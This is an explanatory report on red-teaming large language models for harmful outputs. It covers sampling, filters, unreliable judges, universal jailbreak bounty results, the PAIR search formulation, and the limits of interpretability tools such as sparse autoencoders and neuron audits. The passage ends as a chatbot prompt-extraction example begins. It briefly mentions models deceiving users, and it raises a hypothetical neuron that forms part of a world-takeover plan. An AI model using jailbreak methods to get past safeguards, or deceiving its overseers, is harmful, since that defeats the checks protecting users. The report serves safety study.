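# Adversarial testing of large language models for harmful responses, and the limits of inspecting their parameters

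## What the models are and two ways of checking them

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system fail. For a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, the failure is usually a harmful response, such as usable help with a weapon or working code for a cyberattack. Testers send the model prompts, collect the answers and decide which of them break a rule. The alternative is to work out what the model will do from its internal numbers, which nobody can yet do for models of the size that companies now sell. Testing with prompts also has gaps, and understanding why requires a rough idea of how a model turns a prompt into an answer.

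### From prompt to answer

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its behaviour depends on its *parameters*, which set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Their values come from training rather than from engineers' choices. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the parameters start out random, and training then repeats the same cycle trillions of times: the network predicts the next word of a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely.

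Large language models can have trillions of parameters. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion of them in any one step, according to its developers' paper, *Kimi K3* (2026). In July 2026 Moonshot called it the world's largest "open-weight" model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* put the largest previous Chinese models at 1.6 trillion parameters.

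Models work on *tokens*, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of models in which the smallest has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens and the rest have 250,624, so 100,000 is a fair round figure for vocabulary size.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through a single step with small numbers. The network converts the tokens it has so far into *activations*, numbers that exist only while it processes that particular input. From the activations at the last position it computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

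p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually change. Hydari and Iqbal's example is a customer-service program with only four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
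| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer, which is the main reason the same prompt gives different answers. All three rows use the same parameters and prompt. The last column matters most for safety testing because it shows that an output that almost never appears at a low temperature appears about once in thirteen draws at a high one.

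Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the top-scoring token every time, but a commercial service's responses may still vary. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, the size of a batch depends on how busy the service is, and batch size slightly changes the arithmetic. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab that gives this as the primary cause of the variation. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) show that such noise noticeably changes probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those close to 0 or 1. If this holds for refusals too, repeat tests are least dependable on prompts where the model is about as likely to comply as to refuse. A tester who gets one safe answer has therefore learned little about the prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question.

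### The model and the deployed system

A network trained only to predict the next word will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further, using examples and rewards that favour declining harmful requests. This training changes the parameters to make refusals more probable, but it does not give the network a rule it must obey, and it may leave the underlying knowledge intact. Developers can also keep a "helpful-only" version that never had the harmlessness training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists access to this version among the things an outside assessor might request.

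Filters are a second layer of protection, and most of them sit outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers trained on written rules about chemical weapons, one to screen prompts and one to screen answers. On 5,000 real conversations, the pair raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with classifiers that judge an answer together with its prompt, since some answers look harmless on their own. The first stage checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. The first stage is a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations as input. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

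The same model can therefore be released as quite different products. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, for selected organisations, has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. If a tester sends Fable 5 a dangerous request and gets a harmless reply, Fable 5 may have declined, or a classifier may have flagged the request and Opus 4.8 may have written the reply. The transcript alone may not show which happened, and a result for the deployed system is poor evidence of how the model behaves without its filters. For its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests outright, so that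 Opus 4.8 does not answer them.

### What counts as a harmful response

If a user asks a model how to make a nerve agent, a plain refusal is safe and a correct, complete recipe is harmful. Published rules differ on how to classify two other responses: a confident recipe that would not work, and a response that opens by promising step-by-step instructions but then gives none.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rates answers from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance, and counts a score of 3 ("partial compliance") or higher as harmful. Labellers scored willingness to comply and ignored accuracy, so a useless recipe still counts as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues score answers against a list of details that a useful answer would contain, and call an answer harmful if it earns at least half the score of a model without safeguards. A recipe with most of its details wrong could fall below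 that threshold and still rate as full compliance on the first scale. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), like *A Coin Flip for Safety*, counts an attempt that helps little as harmful, but it treats an answer that keeps the request's frame without its content as a refusal.

Tests produce thousands of answers, so another language model, the *judge*, usually applies the rule, and these judges make large errors. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) gave judges answers that promised a step-by-step guide but didn't contain one. One judge was instructed in writing to treat such answers as harmless, yet rated their harmfulness 0.961 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges differed by about 30% in the success rate they assigned to the same attacks on the same models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm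 Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting violence than unsafe financial advice, and that paraphrasing or translating an answer could change the verdict.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that people checked 6,642 answers an automated judge had marked as harmful, and agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22%. The researchers then ran four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and many scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. These cases were hard because the first judge had already removed the answers it classified as refusals. The judges would score better on ordinary traffic, but attackers' output is different. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule and judge produced it.

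### Outside, inside and in between

*Black-box testing* uses only the inputs given to a model and the outputs it returns. *White-box analysis* uses the parameters, the activations or the *gradients*, which measure how much the output would change if a number in the model or its input changed slightly. Assessors can also get a level of access between these two. The levels below follow Charnock and colleagues, and each includes the one above it.

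| Access | What the assessor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers; sometimes the model's written reasoning, the helpful-only version, or a switch that turns filters off |
| Grey-box | Token scores and probabilities, some activations, the filters' verdicts, further training on the assessor's own data |
| White-box | All activations and gradients, the power to alter internal states, further training towards any objective the assessor sets |

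The borders are not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, puts written reasoning in the grey-box row.

A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate how likely a model is to begin its answer with a given compliant phrase by multiplying the probabilities along the phrase. If the model begins that way once in 10,000 runs, a black-box tester would need something like 10,000 runs to see it. Further training tests whether a dangerous ability remains underneath the refusals. Gradients can indicate which changes to a prompt are worth trying in the search for an attack.

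Developers have reasons to withhold this access. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that a dishonest assessor could misuse a helpful-only version. They think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain these risks. In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the developer decides how much access to give, and outsiders often get only black-box access.

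### Why neither way can be exhaustive

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. A machine that had tried a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in 10⁶⁴. Kimi K3 accepts inputs of up to a million tokens, and with the same vocabulary, the number of possible prompts of that length is a one followed by five million zeros.

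Most of these strings are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave too many to test. If only ten sensible tokens were allowed at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and running them at a million a second would take about three million years. Ignoring the gibberish is also unsafe, because some automated attacks swap tokens one at a time and often end on strings that no person would write. Answers to the same prompt also vary, so running each prompt once would not be enough.

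An assessor who inspected the parameters and fully understood them would not need to try prompts one by one, because the parameters and the software that runs them determine the model's response to every possible prompt. A computer can easily list all 2.8 trillion parameters, but the list does not, as Quanta Magazine puts it, "add up to an explanation". Researchers have to work out which patterns of numbers stand for which concepts and how the parts combine, and for large models they have done so only in fragments. Activations are easier to relate to behaviour, but they exist only for prompts that somebody has run, so an assessor who relies on them still faces the problem of testing 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts.

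### One failure against any number of passes

A single harmful response proves that the model, with the filters and settings tested, can break the rule, however many safe answers it gives elsewhere. This proof depends on correctly judging the response to be harmful, and it does not show how often the model would break the rule.

Safe responses to test prompts do not prove that a model is safe. Two models could give identical answers to a million test prompts even if one of them provides a weapon recipe whenever a prompt contains a rare phrase that the test left out. Concluding that a tested model is safe therefore requires assuming that it responds to untested prompts as it does to tested ones. If the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter, statistics can put an upper limit on the failure rate. Attackers do not choose their prompts at random, so that limit may not hold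 for them.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary programs, saying that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. He allowed an exception for functions with a finite number of possible inputs, because one can try them all. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses this exception. Strictly speaking, a language model qualifies, since its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are both finite, but by the numbers above it has too many possible prompts to test them all.

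Companies have run into the asymmetry in practice, mostly with *jailbreaks*, inputs that get past a model's safeguards. The worst kind is a *universal jailbreak*, which can be reused and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack one version of their filters, with eight target questions about weapons. After 569,000 queries, the attackers had found five serious weaknesses but no single method that got full answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Attackers in a similar programme spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out, so it aims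 to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

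## Why reading a very large network directly is hard

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Researchers face four difficulties. A large model has too many parts for people to study one by one. Many parts have no obvious single meaning. Behaviour arises from many parts acting together, so even if researchers labelled every part correctly, they would still have to explain how the parts interact. Finally, nobody has a test that shows when an explanation is complete. More computing power helps a good deal with the first difficulty but much less with the others.

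### The number of parts

Researchers usually start with the *neuron*. A neuron in a language model multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. It "fires" when that number is far from zero. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. A minute is rarely enough to understand a neuron, but even at that pace, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to examine them all.

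OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes an automated way to explain neurons. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron had fired and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a passage. A program scored the explanation by comparing the predictions with the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. The procedure produced an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but most were poor, and only a little over 1,000, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. The technique also did worse on larger models.

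### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

One reason for the low scores is that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short label covers all four, and knowing that the neuron fired doesn't tell us which of them is in the input.

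The best-known explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A *feature* here is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept the model uses. Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. If each concept had a neuron to itself, two neurons could hold two concepts. The table shows how they can hold five, each with its own pair of activations:

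| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

When plotted, the five pairs are the corners of a regular pentagon. Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it go up for A, B and E and down for C and D, and would call it polysemantic. Later parts of the network can still distinguish the concepts. To detect B, they multiply neuron 1's activation by 0.31 and neuron 2's by 0.95, then add the two. The result is 1.00 if B is present, 0.31 if the input contains A or C instead, and −0.81 for D or E, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates B from the others.

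The arrangement fails when A and C appear together. The neurons then hold the sum of two rows, (0.19, 0.59). The check for B gives 0.62, although B is absent, and the checks for A and C give only 0.19 each. Such collisions matter little if the concepts are rare. If each of the five appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in about 0.1% of inputs.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have neurons. A network with two hidden neurons and five features kept only two of the features when all five were common. As the researchers made the features rarer, it stored four and then all five, arranged in a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room, since a space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that barely interfere with one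 another. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a longer introduction for readers without a mathematical background.

Whether large language models rely on superposition is less certain than many accounts suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls it a hypothesis and says that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they could have other causes. An earlier search through seven models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, found that early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single kind of context.

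### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, the natural remedy is to recover the overlapping features and study those in place of the neurons. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations *x* from one point in the model and works in two stages:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

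The first line is the *encoder*. It turns *x* into a much longer list *f*, with one entry for each candidate feature, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The second line is the *decoder*. It tries to rebuild *x* from *f*, and each column of W₂ is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make this loss small:

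loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f(i)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the entries in *f*, weighted by the constant λ. The penalty pushes *f* to be sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Afterwards, people or other models name each feature based on the text that activates it.

The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the decoder has already learned the five directions and receives (0.31, 0.95), the pair for B. One unit of B rebuilds the pair exactly, but so do 1.62 units of A plus 1.62 units of C. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so only the penalty differs between the two options. It is lower for B alone, because the total is 1 instead of 3.24.

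The same penalty can also lead to a wrong answer. When A and C are both present, the neuron activations are (0.19, 0.59), which equals 0.62 units of B. The penalty is 2 for the true answer and 0.62 for the false one. An autoencoder that minimised its loss would therefore return a weak B, and because this reconstructs the activations perfectly, the loss would not reveal the mistake. Real activation spaces have many more dimensions, and so fewer exact coincidences like this one, but a low loss still does not prove that the features are the ones the model uses.

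Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a single-layer model with 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features. Many were much easier to name than the neurons, such as those for DNA sequences, legal text and Hebrew. Anthropic later extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One of them corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when researchers artificially strengthened this feature, Claude inserted the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant. This is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

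The part of *x* that the decoder fails to rebuild, x − x̂, has no features and therefore no labels, but it can greatly affect the model's predictions. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activations. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An explanation built only on those features would therefore describe a noticeably weaker model than GPT-4.

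The method is most likely to miss rare concepts, because the loss is an average over a huge amount of ordinary text and a direction that matters once in a billion tokens contributes almost nothing to it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them among the 34 million. Safety assessors have more reason to worry about this than most users of the method, since the knowledge needed to answer a question about weapons is probably rarer in ordinary text than the name of a London borough.

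The features that autoencoders recover are also awkward to use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them "boring" ones that track syntax or particular words. Researchers there tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, the assistant had said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest averaged feature was for incorrect answers to number puzzles. But when a judge model had to pick the right turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

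### From features to circuits

*Circuit tracing* is meant to show how a model gets from the prompt to the answer, which a list of active features does not explain. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a sparse replacement for part of the network, similar to an autoencoder, and ran one prompt through it. For each active feature, they calculated how much it contributed to later features and to the final token, which gave a graph with thousands of connections. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features. To test the result, they suppressed or strengthened a group in the real model and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

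When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Time reported another case, in which Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for the rhyming word "rabbit" were active before it began writing the second line.

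Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The graphs include nodes for whatever the replacement network failed to reproduce, and they hold the model's attention patterns fixed without explaining them. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so a graph for a question about Dallas is not evidence about a question on nerve agents.

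Facts are hard to locate in one place in a network, even when each part is readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, which is encouraging for anyone trying to understand how the model recalls it. But the number of neurons involved probably makes it harder to find and remove a single dangerous piece of knowledge.

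There are also mathematical reasons to expect difficulty. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that finding the smallest circuit in a simple feed-forward network is NP-hard. A circuit here is a subset of the network's components that is enough to produce some behaviour, and the smallest one makes the best explanation because it leaves out everything irrelevant. Trying every subset is impractical, since 300 components already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. Many versions of the problem remain intractable even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Some versions that require the circuit to be right for all inputs, rather than just one, belong to a class that theorists believe is harder still.

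These are worst-case results, and they do not show that the networks people actually train are this hard to search. Training may produce structure that makes the search easier. The paper also identifies easier targets, such as a circuit that contains at least one indispensable component but may include unnecessary ones. Still, the proofs rule out a method that quickly finds the smallest explanation in every network. A researcher who finds a neat circuit by heuristic search has no guarantee that a smaller or quite different one doesn't exist.

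### Tests that weakened confidence

Two tests published in early 2025 did much to reduce enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. In one, researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random parameters. These models had learned nothing, so there should have been little in them to explain. Yet the usual summary measures, including automated interpretability scores for the features, were similar for random and trained models. Text contains regularities, and a random network may pass them along to the autoencoder. Some features of trained models clearly reflected learned computation, but a good average score could not establish that.

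Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the other test in March 2025 and published it as *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team compared how well autoencoder features and an ordinary probe could tell from a model's activations whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. A probe is the kind of classifier that Anthropic's newer filters use as a first stage. To build one, researchers record the activations *x* for prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then fit a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that w·x + b is positive for the harmful ones. They do not need a theory of what individual neurons mean.

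The probe did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which matter most here because an attacker will try something the developer has not seen. If the autoencoder had found the model's own concept of harmful intent, one or a few features should have been enough. In a probably related result, autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in models and steering their behaviour. Chris Potts of Stanford University cites this finding in *Methodological disaster zone*.

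Probes detect only properties for which someone has collected labelled examples. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model acts on it. However, probes need little enough computation to run on every conversation.

DeepMind's team then cut back its work on autoencoders, and by the end of the year it had changed its approach more broadly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with Neel Nanda and six other colleagues in December 2025, describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now picks specific safety problems and measures whether a method helps to solve them. By that standard, a crude technique that works is better than an elegant explanation of a network if the explanation doesn't improve any decision.

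### Cammarata's case for reading neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early. His view carries some weight because he helped to create the opposite one at OpenAI, where he worked on the early studies that found polysemantic neurons and started the project that had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He now says the famous examples of superposition are mistakes, though he describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

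Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of its neurons fired for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks combine unrelated things in a single neuron. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost wholly uninterpretable, which he blames on ordinary faults in the network's design. After improvements to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

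Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. He found instead that the smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a large network had several neurons. This is the best evidence in the essay against superposition as a general rule, although it comes from image models.

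For the apparently mixed neurons that remain, Cammarata proposes what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. A neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its meanings were arbitrary.

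The numbers that drew most attention were for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, since neurons in current models can produce strongly negative numbers as well as strongly positive ones. Many readers set the 90% beside the 1.7% that his own project had managed in 2023. The blog thezvi, which was otherwise enthusiastic about the work, objected that the two are not comparable. Setting out the figures shows why:

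| Figure | Model | What the researchers counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | Explanation scored at least 0.8 at predicting activations |
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | The project's most generous measure |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| Roughly 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

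The 1.7% and 90% figures differ in model, unit and standard. Counting poles instead of neurons would alone raise the figure, because a neuron with clear but unrelated meanings at its two ends would count as two successes instead of one failure. The 70% figure, which Hindustan Times reports, is a fairer comparison with 1.7% because the model is the same. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. But in 2023 a short text had to predict activations, while in 2026 a researcher with much better AI tools judged whether a neuron had one main meaning. Some of the increase must come from better tools and some from an easier standard, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures.

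Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends heavily on how far down into weak activations the researcher looks and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, which readers could count as one concept with related associations or as three separate concepts.

### The technical paper and the replies

Goodfire published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not directly check the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B, but it replaces a judgement about meaning with things that others can measure.

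In one experiment, researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, its average error at predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of what neurons contribute therefore comes from a small number of strong activations. The researchers also traced what each neuron did in different contexts and found that most had either one role or one that was far more important than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have several distinct roles.

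AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model that had read only the description could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, but only where the neuron fired strongly. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The last test is the hardest to pass by luck, because a description that merely fitted the examples would not indicate what a stronger example should look like.

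Separate work supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as autoencoder features did, and built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than at what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but adds the name John in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

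These results make it hard to maintain that neurons are hopeless units of study, but they help much less with safety assessment. The 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, and weak activations could barely affect that average yet determine the answer to one unusual prompt. The 95% can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand and the judge errs equally often in both directions, then among 100,000 passages the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000. The reply to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) starts from the field's original purpose of anticipating harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. Measurements on familiar text are weak evidence about those situations.

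Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes the most important objection. He thinks researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee that their picture is complete. His example, in Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Researchers could accurately label the neuron "pointed objects" and still miss the plan. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he also told readers that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

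Cammarata answers part of this by predicting that understanding will compound, as in a crossword, because every neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing. If so, mapping the whole network may be easier than hunting for "deception" in a mass of unexplained parts. The prediction is testable, but nobody has yet completed such a map for a large language model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people now understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. His figure can be consistent with Cammarata's 90% because he is estimating how much of a model's computation people can explain, not how many of its parts have a main job.

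### Whether full understanding is feasible

Before the essay appeared, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued against mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which AI Frontiers published in May 2025. They argue that a large model is a complex system whose behaviour emerges from a vast number of interactions, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out too much to be reliable. They also argue that researchers have moved from one promising technique to the next for over a decade with little practical return. They cite months of work on how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The resulting explanation held only partly when the format of the questions changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's activations and control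 behaviour at that level.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the case for the programme a month earlier in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that many risks from AI are hard to assess because nobody can see inside the models, and that behaviour alone may not reveal that a model is deceiving its users. He compared the goal to a brain scan, a general examination that finds problems the examiner did not know to look for. He wanted Anthropic to be able to detect most model problems reliably this way by 2027. He thought recent progress on features and circuits made that realistic, but warned that models might become extremely powerful before the tools were ready.

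The two sides disagree more about how much understanding is enough than about the facts. A scan that finds most problems can be useful, as medical scans are, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about complexity does not rule that out. Their argument is stronger against the hope of certifying a model by understanding all of it. Even sympathetic researchers doubt that this is possible. Chris Olah, who leads much of Anthropic's work in the area, has said that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*). *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* also questions the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe a model. Some of what a network does may not consist of nameable features.

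Laboratories now favour the modest goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year from trying to understand networks fully to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The update appeared on 3 December, seven weeks after Cammarata's essay. Lindsey does not say the team shifted because the old goal is impossible. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so assessors who read only the text may miss more. The team therefore wants tools that monitor activations directly, even if they explain only part of what the model is doing.

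### From "this part means X" to "no input produces harm"

Even if Cammarata is right and somebody has correctly labelled every neuron in a commercial model, an assessor would still have most of the work to do to show that the model could not give a harmful response.

A harmful response seldom depends on a single part of the network. The neurons that help a model describe a nerve agent probably include ones for solvents, temperatures and the order of steps in a procedure, which also help it answer a chemistry student. Removing them all would ruin the model for ordinary use. The danger comes from how the parts combine, and 100,000 labelled parts form about 5 billion pairs and 167 trillion groups of three. Nobody can tell from the labels which few of these combinations will matter.

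The assessor would also need to define "harmful response" in terms of activations. People and judge models already disagree about which finished answers are harmful, and the rule would have to classify the same borderline cases before the model had written anything. The rule would also have to hold for all inputs, but a circuit traced on a set of prompts, even a million, explains only those prompts. The assessor would have to prove that no sequence of tokens can activate the network's parts in a combination that makes a harmful response likely. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of just 20 tokens. Nobody has a proof of that kind for any model of commercial size.

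## How adversarial testing is carried out

Nobody can prove that no input will make a large model respond harmfully, so testers search for inputs that do. They write down what the system must not do, produce candidate inputs, send them to the system and score the responses. They use the scores to choose which inputs to develop further. Testers then sort the failures into groups, the developer repairs the system, and the process starts again. People or programs can do any of this work, and the main methods differ mostly in how they produce the next input.

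Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, state the problem in one line:

find a prompt P such that Judge(P, R) = 1, where R is drawn from q(P)

Here q(P) is the target model's probability distribution over responses to P, and the judge returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. A search counts any response scored 1 as a success, so it can find harmless responses that the judge misclassified as well as harmful ones.

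### The loop applied to a cake recipe

Suppose a bakery owner puts the recipe for the shop's lemon cake in its chatbot's instructions so that the chatbot can answer questions about allergens, but tells it never to reveal the recipe. The figures in this example are invented.

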